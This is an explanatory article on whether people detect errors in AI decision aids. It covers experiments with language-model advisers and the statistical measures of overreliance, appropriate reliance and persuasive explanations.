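# Do people follow an AI decision aid's evidence and explanations when the aid may be wrong?

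## The decision-aid experiment and its vocabulary

A decision aid is a system that gives a person advice or information for a decision they must make. For example, a doctor may read a scan alongside a program's suggested diagnosis, or a buyer may ask a chatbot whether a second-hand car is worth its price. The person makes the final decision, but this is a safeguard only if people can tell when the advice is wrong. To help them, many aids show reasons or source documents with their answers. Since the 1990s, psychologists and later computer scientists have run controlled experiments to test whether people catch the aid's errors and whether the reasons or documents make any difference.

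Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or assessed a used car before. Each participant judged whether the seller's asking price was reasonable or too high in 16 listings, which showed photographs, mileage, registration year and equipment. Next to each listing was an answer that the language model GPT-5.1 had produced in advance. Some participants saw only this answer, while others also saw a short text arguing for it. Half of the participants were also shown what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Participants had to spend at least 20 seconds on a listing before deciding. Three independent car experts had determined the right answer for every listing, and the researchers picked the listings so that GPT-5.1 was right on 75 percent of them.

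Unlike a record of everyday use, a decision-aid experiment has a known right answer. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges between users and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. When users replied to a checkable claim, they asked for support or disputed the claim 28.7 percent of the time. The transcripts don't show whether the claims were true or what the users went on to do, so we can't tell whether users were right to leave the claim unquestioned in the other 71 percent of replies.

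The car trial has one step, so it doesn't show what the participant would have said without GPT-5.1. Most researchers add a first judgement. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, participants answered alone, saw the advice, and then answered again. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions unaided, then saw the answer of an assistant running on Llama-4 Scout together with the passages it cited, rated whether those passages supported the answer, and gave a final answer. Because the physicians had first answered unaided, the researchers could count how many of the 736 pairs of answers went from wrong to right (110) and from right to wrong (23).

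A two-step experiment may make participants more careful than usual, because they have to give their own answer before they see the AI's advice. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) lists this requirement, called cognitive forcing in the literature, among the known techniques against uncritical acceptance. The participants are also rarely professionals. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 relied on lay people, and in 7 of them the researchers had made up the "AI" advice themselves.

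Warren and colleagues' own experiment helps distinguish the kinds of information an aid can show, because it kept them separate. Its 208 participants assessed claims from fact-checking websites, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as was used to build it. For that claim, the screen showed the verdict "False", a certainty of 31 percent, a few numbered paragraphs of reasons, and two boxes that opened to reveal source documents. The verdict, which came from the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, is the *recommendation*, the answer the aid proposes. The percentage is a form of *stated reliability*, which is whatever users learn about how often the aid is right or how sure it is in the case at hand. The paragraphs are the *explanation*, the reasons shown for the recommendation. The documents are an *evidence display*, a presentation of the facts, features or texts that bear on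 the possible answers.

An explanation can be visual instead of verbal. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), participants judged whether a hotel review was genuine or fake, and the explanation highlighted the ten words that a separate method had identified as most important to the program's prediction. Highlights like these are an attempt to show how the system reached its answer, but not every explanation is. When GPT-5.1 writes a paragraph defending "overpriced", that paragraph is further output, which may or may not match whatever produced the verdict. Some displays are *two-sided*, meaning they show evidence for and against an answer. One version of the windmill explanation was two-sided because it cited one passage that contradicted the claim and another that agreed with it.

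*Overreliance* is following the aid when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. *Appropriate reliance* is avoiding both. Mishra and colleagues' participants followed GPT-5.1 on 56 to 65 percent of the listings where it was wrong, depending on the display, and rejected it on 23 to 32 percent of those where it was right.

### Trust is not reliance

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what people do with the advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that either can occur without the other. A person may have to use a system they think poorly of, or may think highly of a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

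Warren and colleagues found that participants who reported more trust in the system used its verdicts more often. The correlation was .425, so reported trust accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same figures under the label "subjective reliance", so it helps to check what a study measured before accepting its terms. Overreliance can also arise without trust, and Warren and colleagues mention plain error and the wish to avoid responsibility as other sources.

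Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes an older case in which pilots in a flight simulator received a false engine-fire message, after a reminder that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. A survey alone would have made them seem more sceptical of the message than they were in the simulator.

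### From cockpits to explanations

That simulator study belongs to research on *automation bias*, the tendency to use automated cues instead of looking and thinking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, gives the standard definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows an incorrect instruction from the aid. Commission errors are closely related to overreliance on a recommendation.

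In 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues published the best-known measurement of how often people follow an aid's wrong recommendations and miss events it fails to announce. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students did a simplified flight task, half of them with a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. The aid made six recommendations that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them, or about 65 percent. Only one student followed none. The aid also failed to announce six real events, and its users missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 in the group without an aid.

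The students in that study underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its directives were right 82 percent of the time when the actual figure was 94 percent. The group with the aid responded correctly to about 89 events in 100, compared with 84 for the group without it. An aid can therefore improve overall performance and still lead people into errors that they would not have made alone.

Effects were larger in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 percent among the very experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which may have led the radiologists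 to trust the later ones. The problem persists in later experiments with language models, such as the one with car listings, although the tasks differ too much for their rates to be compared. Warren and colleagues' participants, who could easily open the source documents, used wrong verdicts 36 percent of the time and right ones 73 percent.

The two-step trial also comes from psychological research on advice between people, in which a "judge" answers, hears from an "advisor", and answers again. Psychologists call this set-up the judge-advisor system. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in this research rely more on advisors with a good record, and that in some studies they noticed an advisor's quality even when nobody told them the right answers. Results were mixed when the advisor was a computer. Dietvorst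 and colleagues (2015) popularised the term "algorithm aversion" for trusting a computer less than its record deserves, and Logg and colleagues (2019) popularised "algorithm appreciation" for a readiness to follow its advice. Later work has found both, so we cannot tell from a general dislike or fondness for machines alone whether people will reject a particular piece of bad advice.

Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports that study after study had failed to find less overreliance when the aid gave explanations. Mishra and colleagues give a sensible reason to expect explanations to help. A user who sees only a recommendation can do little more than compare it with their own hunch, whereas a user who also sees the reasons can inspect them and notice when they are bad.

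### What a reasonable user would do

Overreliance, as defined above, depends on how the case turned out, which the person does not yet know when deciding. They have some confidence in their own answer and some idea of how often the aid is right. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief on new evidence, gives the method for combining the two.

Suppose that a case has two possible answers, A and B. The user believes A with probability $h$. The aid is right with probability $a$, whichever answer is the true one, and its errors are independent of the user's. If the aid says B, the probability that A is right becomes

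$$P(A \mid \text{aid says } B) = \frac{h(1-a)}{h(1-a) + (1-h)\,a}.$$

If a user is 80 percent sure of A in each of 100 cases, and that confidence is deserved, A is right in 80 of them. An aid that is right 75 percent of the time will wrongly answer B in 20 of those 80 cases, and correctly answer B in 15 of the 20 cases where B is right. The aid therefore answers B 35 times, and A is right in 20 of those cases, or 57 percent. When the aid answers B, the user should be much less sure of A than before, but should still choose it.

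With an aid that is right 90 percent of the time, A is now right in 8 cases and B in 18. A therefore has only an 8 in 26, or 31 percent, chance of being right, and the user should switch to B. The better choice changes at the point where the aid and the user are equally likely to be right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses the same rule, under which users keep their own answer if it is more likely to be right than the aid's and otherwise follow the aid.

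Following an aid that turns out to be wrong is not always a mistake in reasoning. A user who switches does what the odds require, but A was right in 8 of those 26 cases, and the experiment records those switches as overreliance. A user who sticks with A against the weaker aid will be wrong in 15 of 35 cases, which the experiment records as under-reliance. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes the general point that a choice can be right on the probabilities beforehand and look wrong afterwards.

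Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, want to replace the outcome-based definition for this reason. They compare people with an ideal Bayesian who sees the case, the person's own answer and the aid's, and picks whichever answer has the better expected result. People over-rely if, when the two answers differ, they choose the aid's more often than the ideal Bayesian would. Guo and colleagues also want to measure how much expected accuracy each error loses, because counting right and wrong choices treats all errors alike. In the example, switching to B on the weaker aid's advice loses 14 percentage points of expected accuracy, while refusing to switch on the stronger aid's advice loses 38.

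This does not excuse the participants in Skitka's cockpit experiment at all, because the students knew the gauges were always right, so a directive that contradicted them had to be wrong. The used-car experiment is harder to judge. Someone who agreed with GPT-5.1 on every listing would have been right 75 percent of the time, while the participants were right between 62 and 67 percent of the time. They rejected right advice about twice as often as they rejected wrong advice. By the outcome-based definition, they over-relied on more than half of the wrong recommendations. But if they could not tell which recommendations were wrong, the best strategy under the benchmark would have been to follow the aid more often, even though that meant following more of its errors.

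The benchmark makes assumptions that real users do not meet. One is that a user who is 80 percent confident is right 80 percent of the time. When Jones and colleagues tested their 30 two-option questions on 90 students, average confidence was 64 percent and average accuracy was 47 percent. They had picked questions that people tend to get wrong, so the gap is wider than usual, but a user this overconfident who weighs the advice against their stated confidence will keep their own answer too often. Another assumption is that the user and the aid make independent errors. If both rely on the same flattering photographs, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. When a user is 80 percent confident in A and the 75 percent aid also picks A, the user's confidence should rise to 92 percent if their errors are independent, but by less if they share errors. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI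 Collaboration* (2026) finds that such overlap lowers the value of advice even for a user who reasons perfectly.

Guo and colleagues note that explanations don't help an ideal Bayesian, because an explanation only repackages the case and the recommendation, which this reasoner has already used fully. A source document the user has not seen could help even an ideal Bayesian, because it can contain new facts. Real users overlook things, so explanations can help them. If the aid is right 90 percent of the time but its stated reason misreads the mileage, the chance that it is right about this car may well be below the user's own 80 percent, and a user who notices the error should keep their own answer.

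Researchers disagree about whether people notice when an aid is wrong. Some think explanations mainly persuade, so people follow the aid more often whether it is right or wrong. Others think people will check the advice if checking takes less effort than working out the case alone, or if enough depends on the answer. A third view, which Tim Miller has developed under the name evaluative AI, is that the recommendation itself is the problem, and that an aid should instead show the evidence for and against the answers the user is considering.

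## How overreliance is measured

To find out whether people notice an aid's errors, researchers count how often people follow its wrong advice. They do this in several ways, and the same set of answers can show heavy overreliance on one measure and very little on another.

Suppose a user works through 100 cases, each with two possible answers. The user is right 60 percent of the time without the aid. The aid is right in 75 cases, and its errors are independent of the user's. For each case, the user answers, sees the aid's recommendation, and answers again.

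| First answer | Recommendation | Cases | Final answers that match the aid | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The user ends up right 69 times, which is better than working alone but worse than copying the aid every time. This user's overreliance is 52 percent, 20 percent or 7 percent, depending on the definition.

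### Agreement with wrong advice

The simplest measure is the share of wrong recommendations that the final answer matches:

$$\text{agreement with wrong advice} = \frac{\text{final answers that match a wrong recommendation}}{\text{all wrong recommendations}}$$

In the table, this is 13 out of 25, or 52 percent. The experimenter needs only the right answer to each case and the participant's final answer, so the measure works even when participants see the advice from the start, as they did in the used-car experiment.

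However, the user made 10 of the 13 matching errors before seeing the aid. A user who never looked at the aid would also have matched those 10 by *chance agreement*, and would seem to over-rely 40 percent of the time. In a task with two options, someone who ignores the aid and is right on a share $u$ of the cases where it errs will match $1-u$ of its errors, so someone who flips a coin will match half.

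Chance agreement can be high, because people and programs often fail on the same difficult cases. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets from experiments published between 2019 and 2024, with more than 41,000 judgements of skin lesions, faked videos, hotel reviews and other material. One of the aids was ChatGPT 3.5, and the others were specialised classifiers. In cases where the aid was wrong and one person working alone was right, a second person who had not seen the aid either gave its wrong answer 53 percent of the time. People who had the right answer and then saw wrong advice switched to it only 20 percent of the time. An experimenter who looked only at final answers could easily mistake shared errors for the influence of the aid.

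A control group that works without the aid can correct for this. If the control group matches a share $m_0$ of the wrong recommendations and the group with the aid matches $m_1$, then the share of possible changes that the aid actually caused is

$$\frac{m_1 - m_0}{1 - m_0}.$$

For the user in the table, this is (52 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 20 percent. Berger and colleagues used this correction for the datasets that lacked first answers. Their estimates for all ten datasets imply that, compared with unaided work, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points and right advice raised it by about 5.5.

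An unknown part of the overreliance measured in the used-car experiment is chance agreement. Comparisons between displays are more reliable than the absolute figures if researchers assign people to displays at random and use the same cases for each display. Chance agreement should then be about the same in every group, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

### Switching and weight of advice

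If participants give a first answer, researchers can leave out the cases where the user and the aid agreed from the start:

$$\text{switching} = \frac{\text{final answers changed to match the aid}}{\text{cases where the first answer and the aid disagreed}}$$

The user in the table switched in 15 of 45 disagreements, or 33 percent. Guo and colleagues define reliance itself this way, because someone who already agrees with the aid doesn't have to choose between two answers.

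*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) shows that measuring agreement and measuring switching can give different results. Participants in Japan predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five simple programs whose reasons GPT-4o had put into words. Final answers matched the advice 80 percent of the time with one program, and matched the majority 85 percent of the time with five. But switching did not rise significantly, and neither did any other measure of reliance. The averages imply that about 70 percent of first answers already matched the advice with one program, and about 75 percent matched the majority with five. That difference would account for roughly 3 of the 5 points by which final agreement rose.

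The switching score doesn't show whether users were right to switch. In the table, 12 of the 15 switches corrected an error and 3 created one, but a user whose 15 switches all created errors would have the same score.

When the answer is a number, such as the price of a house, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Psychologists measure how far they move with the *weight of advice*:

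$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

A user who values a house at 300,000 euros, sees the aid's estimate of 400,000 and settles on 330,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. The weight is 0 if the user ignores the advice, 0.5 if the user moves halfway to it and 1 if the user adopts it. When there are only two possible answers, the weight is always 0 or 1, so its average is the switching rate.

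Like switching, the weight of advice measures how much the advice influenced the user, but not whether it helped. In this example, the weight is 0.3 whether the house is worth 310,000 euros or 400,000. In the first case, the user's error has grown from 10,000 to 20,000 euros, and in the second, the user should have moved much further towards the advice.

The ratio can also be extreme or undefined when the first estimate is close to the advice. A user who goes from 399,000 to 402,000 after advice of 400,000 has a weight of 3, and if the first estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined. Researchers have to decide whether to drop or cap such values, which can change the average. The formula a study used is also worth checking, because the appendix to Raees and Papangelis' review prints the fraction upside down, which would give a user who ignored the advice an infinite score.

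### Corrected errors and kept answers

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that separates good switches from bad ones:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{own errors corrected by following right advice}}{\text{own errors that met right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

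The user in the table corrected 12 of 30 errors and kept 12 of 15 right answers, so the scores are 40 and 80 percent. Overreliance in this sense is the 3 right answers that the user gave up, or 20 percent of the 15. The 10 errors that the user and the aid shared do not count. Schemmer and colleagues argue that it matters, especially ethically, whether an aid led someone into an error or the person would have made it anyway.

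The 7 percent figure in the review's appendix comes from dividing the same 3 cases by all 45 disagreements. Readers therefore have to check the denominators before comparing "overreliance" figures from two papers.

Reporting both shares helps distinguish better judgement from a greater willingness to follow, because people who only follow the aid more often will correct more of their errors but keep fewer of their right answers. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and some saw highlights on the words that had influenced the program. People with highlights corrected 39 percent of their errors, compared with 30 percent for people without them. They kept 69 percent of their right answers, compared with 72 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

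These shares can rest on very few cases. Each participant judged 16 reviews, the program was wrong on half of them, and people working alone were right about 55 percent of the time. Each person therefore had, on average, about four chances to keep a right answer against wrong advice, so changing one answer moved their score by about 25 percentage points. Averages over a hundred people are much steadier, but such a short test can't reliably identify which individuals over-rely.

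The two scores also leave out every case where the user and the aid agreed at first. In the table, these are 55 of the 100 cases, including the 10 where both were wrong. If an explanation had exposed the aid's mistake in one of those 10 and led the user to the right answer, neither score would have changed.

Asking for a first answer can make people more careful than usual, but Schemmer and colleagues warn that it may also make them stick to that answer. They suggest predicting the first answer instead, using a model built from the answers of people who worked without the aid.

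In a 2021 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, some participants predicted whether an offender would be rearrested and then saw a program's estimate, while others saw the estimate from the start. The two groups' accuracy did not clearly differ. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the best attainable score differed between the groups, so similar accuracy need not mean that people used the advice equally well.

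### Following too often or in the wrong cases

A user can lose accuracy by following the aid too often or too rarely. A user can also follow it about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate these losses by comparing four scores:

- $B$ is the score that people actually achieved.
- $R$ is the score of their ideal Bayesian reasoner.
- $R^m$ is the score of an ideal reasoner who has to follow the aid in the same share of disagreements as the real user, but can pick the best cases to do so.
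- $R_0$ is the score from always using the aid's answer or always using the person's, whichever is better.

The two losses are then

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_0}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_0}.$$

Suppose an ideal reasoner could tell who was right in all 45 disagreements in the table. It would follow the aid 30 times, keep the user's answer 15 times, and finish with 90 right answers. The real user followed the aid in only 15 disagreements and finished with 69 right answers, 21 fewer than the ideal. An ideal reasoner limited to following the aid 15 times would do so only when the user was wrong, and would finish with 75. So the user lost 15 right answers by following the aid too rarely and 6 by choosing the wrong cases. Always copying the aid also gives 75 right answers, 15 below the ideal. Dividing each loss by this 15 gives a reliance loss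 of 1.0 and a discrimination loss of 0.4.

By this definition the user under-relies, even though they agreed with wrong advice 52 percent of the time. The used-car experiment had the same conflict, and Guo and colleagues point to it in several other experiments.

Their reanalysis of a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues shows why the distinction matters for design. Participants answered law-school admission questions with an aid that was about as accurate as they were. They followed it more often than the ideal reasoner would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Making these users more sceptical in general would barely have helped, because they needed help recognising which recommendations were bad.

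The framework's results depend on how realistic its ideal reasoner is. When every case is a different text, a calculation fitted to the results can give the right answer to each one in hindsight, which no real person could do. Guo and colleagues used this upper limit in their main analyses. Their conclusions held when they instead grouped similar cases and worked out the best choice for each group, which gives a more cautious estimate. Even so, part of what they call discrimination loss may come from information that nobody could have extracted from the case.

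Berger and colleagues make a similar separation without an ideal reasoner, using signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people tell a signal from noise. Let $H$ be the share of right advice that people adopt when it contradicts them, and $F$ the share of wrong advice. The function $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

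The score $d'$ measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and is zero if they can't. A positive $c$ means that they tend to reject advice, and a negative $c$ that they tend to accept it. Across the ten datasets, people adopted 34 percent of right opposing advice and 20 percent of wrong opposing advice, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.43 and a $c$ of about 0.63. They could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but they tended to reject opposing advice even when it was right.

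People were less accurate because they often kept their own answer when the aid's was different. The aid's answer differed from theirs and was right in 21 percent of all cases, and differed and was wrong in 13 percent. After these disagreements, people ended up right in about 17.5 percent of all cases. They would have been right in 21 percent if they had always switched to the aid's answer.

### How often the aid is wrong in the experiment

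Researchers often show participants more errors than the aid would make in use, because participants would otherwise have to judge many more cases to see enough errors. The program in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment was right on 86 percent of reviews in testing, so a participant would have had to read about 57 ordinary reviews to see eight errors. The researchers instead picked 16 reviews, half of which the program got wrong. But raising the error rate this way can change which display performs better.

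Take two displays in a task with two options. With display A, users follow 90 percent of right advice and 60 percent of wrong advice. With display B, they follow 70 percent of right advice and 20 percent of wrong advice. If the aid is right with probability $a$, and users follow a share $f_r$ of its right advice and $f_w$ of its wrong advice, their accuracy is

$$a f_r + (1-a)(1-f_w).$$

| | Aid right 75% of the time | Aid right 50% of the time |
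|---|---|---|
| Display A | 77.5% | 65% |
| Display B | 72.5% | 75% |

In an experiment where half the advice is wrong, display B would score 10 points higher than display A, but display A would do better in use if the aid is right 75 percent of the time. The two displays do equally well when the aid is right two-thirds of the time. Above that rate, users gain more by following more right advice with display A than they lose by following more wrong advice.

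Users of display B are better at telling right advice from wrong, with a gap of 50 points between the two rates compared with 30 for display A. But they are also more cautious, and when the aid is fairly accurate, they lose more correct decisions through caution than they gain through better judgement. A display that made people reject all advice would reduce overreliance to zero, so a fall in overreliance is not evidence of better decisions unless we also know how often people followed right advice.

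The better display also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If following wrong advice does twice as much harm as rejecting right advice, the break-even accuracy rises from 67 to 80 percent, and display B becomes the better choice for an aid that is right 75 percent of the time. This could easily be the case in medicine, where a missed cancer may do much more harm than an unnecessary test.

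If the program errs too often in an experiment, a display can also look less useful than it is. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the measured rates imply that highlights raised accuracy by about 1.5 points when the program was right half the time. If people behaved the same way with the program at its normal accuracy of 86 percent, the gain would be about 3.5 points. This assumes that people's first answers were equally accurate whether the program was right or wrong. People corrected few of their errors, but they were right 55 percent of the time alone and had little reason to defer to a program that was right only half the time. The same behaviour at the program's normal accuracy would leave them right on only 64 to 68 percent of reviews, while copying the program would make them right on 86 percent.

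If a paper reports the rates for right and wrong advice separately, researchers can recalculate its results for an aid of any accuracy. This assumes that people would behave the same way however often the aid erred, which is doubtful if they notice its errors and become warier. An experiment in which the aid errs at a realistic rate avoids this assumption, but needs more cases or participants to observe enough errors.

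### What researchers report

Researchers have not settled on how to measure appropriate reliance, as a review published by Raees and Papangelis in April 2026 shows. From 729 search results, they kept 22 studies that measured it from behaviour, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Sixteen studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 a measure of overreliance and 8 a measure of under-reliance. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measure of corrected errors, 9 used their measure of kept answers, and only one used the weight of advice.

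Ten of the 22 studies took what the review calls the traditional view, which counts any match with wrong advice as overreliance. Another ten took Schemmer and colleagues' view, which leaves out cases where the user and the aid agreed from the start. A shared initial error therefore counts as overreliance only in the first group. The remaining two studies used a scheme by Federico Cabitza and colleagues that gives a separate label to each of the eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. Because these definitions differ, an average rate of overreliance across all the studies would mean very little.

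The 22 studies are probably better than the field as a whole, because Raees and Papangelis excluded work that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. But fewer of them measured under-reliance than overreliance, and Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance changes over time. Nearly all the measures assume that there is a fixed right answer and that the user can accept or reject the AI's advice. This doesn't suit a language model that writes a long reply with some parts right and others wrong.

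### Whether long experiments cause overreliance

Participants in these experiments often make 20 to 50 similar decisions in a row, which few people do with an aid in everyday life. They may get bored and start clicking through without thinking. If so, some of the overreliance researchers have measured could come from the experiment rather than the aid.

In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues had 47 participants read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options, with a recommendation from a simple statistical model. The researchers divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, each with exactly one wrong recommendation. Some participants did all 50 in one sitting, while others received one block at a time on their phones, with at least an hour between blocks. Half of the conditions also included highlighted words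 as explanations.

Overreliance, measured as agreement with wrong advice, rose during the series. Among people who completed the series in one sitting, the fitted rate rose from about 47 percent in the first block to about 60 percent in the last. They also spent less time on each biography as they went on. Chance agreement alone is unlikely to explain the rise, because the biographies were in random order and the later ones were no harder on average. But tired people may make more errors of their own, and some of those would match the aid's.

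Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in participants' overall rates of overreliance between one sitting and ten short sessions, which is evidence against long sittings as the cause of the rise over time. In a block-by-block analysis, people with short sessions even appeared to over-rely more. This is weak evidence that short sessions do harm, because the analysis used 40 group averages from the same few people, with only about a dozen participants behind each average. The rise over time disappeared for people who had short sessions and no explanations, but these groups were also very small.

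The short sessions may not have been a fair test, because participants complained about how many there were. People may also come to trust an aid more as they use it, however the researchers arrange the tasks. Zhang and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right. If growing trust is the cause, the same rise could happen at work, where people may use an aid for months.

The length of the series is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The fitted rate was already about 47 percent in the first five biographies, before anyone had much time to get tired, though some of that must be chance agreement. Agreement with wrong advice was also high in the used-car experiment, which had only 16 listings.

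## The view that explanations persuade whether or not the aid is right

Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in a 2021 experiment with law-school admission questions that explanations made people more likely to accept the aid's answer whether or not it was right. Language models have since made explanations much easier to read, because they can give reasons for almost any answer in ordinary prose. Some researchers expect this to make overreliance worse.

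Their argument starts from people's habit of taking a good explanation as a sign of a right answer. The habit works well between people, because someone who knows why an answer is right can usually explain it clearly, while someone who is guessing tends to hesitate. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Graeber and colleagues, in which hesitations and hedges helped listeners judge how reliable another person's explanation was. A language model's text has few such signs. A paragraph defending the wrong drug can quote the patient's real laboratory values and read just as smoothly as one defending the right drug. Readers with this habit will therefore follow both right and wrong advice more often when it comes with an explanation.

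This view depends on a disputed claim, that explanations of wrong answers look as good as explanations of right ones. If they do, then when the aid is wrong, people who see explanations should give up more of their own right answers than people who don't, whereas they should give up fewer if they can see the flaws.

### GPT-4o's advice to medical students

Khanna and colleagues tested the argument on 257 medical students in their clinical years at a large teaching hospital in Wuhan. Each student worked through 15 cases that described a patient and listed five drugs, one of which was right. The student divided 100 points among the drugs by how likely each was to be right, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. The payment scheme rewarded honest estimates. The cases came from a set of 817 exam questions, of which GPT-4o answered 73.4 percent correctly. On ten similar questions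 without help, the students were right 61.7 percent of the time.

Half of the students saw only the advice, and the other half also saw a paragraph of reasons. For one patient, a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack, GPT-4o recommended atorvastatin over fenofibrate. The explanation consisted of his laboratory values and an argument that drugs like atorvastatin should come first even though his triglycerides were far above the recommended level.

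The table shows how many of the 100 points students gave the right drug, on average, after seeing the advice.

| Student's first answer | Advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | Right | 87.4 | 93.7 |
| All students | Wrong | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7 | 21.3 |

Explanations added 6.3 points when the advice was right and took away 4.9 points when it was wrong. Both effects were larger when the advice contradicted the student's first answer. Explanations for right advice made students who had started with a wrong drug about 14 points more likely to give the right one, while explanations for wrong advice made students who had started with the right drug about 14 points less likely to give it. We would expect this if explanations persuade whether or not the advice is right.

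Wrong advice did a lot of harm even without an explanation. Students who saw only the advice ended up with an average of just 35.7 points on a drug that had been their first choice.

Khanna and colleagues have stronger evidence that explanations pushed students towards the recommendation, right or wrong, than that explanations made students worse at telling right advice from wrong. They base the second claim on the finding that explanations increased the shift in students' beliefs more when the advice was wrong. But wrong advice probably contradicted the students' first answers more often, which left their beliefs more room to move. Students who saw no explanations also shifted further after wrong advice than after right advice.

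Some students saw a single recommended drug, while others saw GPT-4o's top two drugs with probabilities, such as 70 and 30 percent. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered scores by 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among those who didn't, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a convincing explanation makes students feel certain when the probabilities should leave them in doubt.

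However, students who saw probabilities also had more points to lose. When the advice was wrong and had no explanation, they had 18.2 points on the right drug, compared with 10.4 for students who saw a single recommendation. Adding an explanation reduced both figures by roughly a third. Even with an explanation, students who saw probabilities had 11.6 points on the right drug, slightly more than the others had without one. Students who saw probabilities were also shown the name of a second drug, which may sometimes have been the right one.

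### The persuasiveness weight and implied accuracy

Khanna and colleagues describe the effect of an explanation as an extra factor in Bayes' rule. Suppose that the aid is right with probability $\mu$ and, when it errs, is equally likely to name any of the other four drugs. A recommendation should then multiply the odds on the recommended drug by

$$\frac{\mu}{(1-\mu)/4}.$$

An explanation multiplies the odds again, by a *persuasiveness weight*:

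$$\psi = e^{\lambda q}.$$

Here $q$ is how good the explanation seems, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the reader responds to $q$. If explanations of right and wrong answers seem equally good, their quality doesn't indicate whether the aid is right, so the weight should be 1, which means $\lambda = 0$. Khanna and colleagues assume that the explanations are equally good on average, so any weight above 1 counts as a mistake in their model.

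To estimate how much students relied on the advice, they run Bayes' rule backwards. If a student gives the recommended drug a probability of $p$ before the advice and $d$ after it, the *implied accuracy* is the accuracy the aid would need for that change to be reasonable:

$$\mu_{\text{implied}} = \frac{d(1-p)/4}{p(1-d) + d(1-p)/4}.$$

A student who goes from 30 to 85 percent is treating the aid as about 77 percent accurate. (Khanna and colleagues give 85 percent for this example, but that doesn't follow from their formula.)

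Explanations raised the students' average implied accuracy from 83.9 to 88.2 percent when the advice was right and from 75.8 to 79.2 percent when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues emphasise that 88.2 percent is 15.2 points above the true accuracy of 73 percent, but explanations account for only 4.3 points of that gap.

The increase of 3 to 4 points with explanations measures persuasion better than the distance from 73 percent does, because a high implied accuracy is not always an error. A student who recognises the recommended drug as the right one has good reason to be more confident than the aid's average record would justify. The instructions stated only that GPT-4o was right more than 70 percent of the time, so it was reasonable for students to treat it as 76 percent accurate.

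In the earlier example, a user is 80 percent sure of A and the aid's answer is B. If there are only two possible answers and the user treats the aid as 73 percent accurate, the user should still be 60 percent sure of A. This falls to 56 percent if the user treats the aid as 75.8 percent accurate, the students' figure for wrong advice without an explanation. It falls to 51 percent if the user treats it as 79.2 percent accurate, their figure for wrong advice with an explanation.

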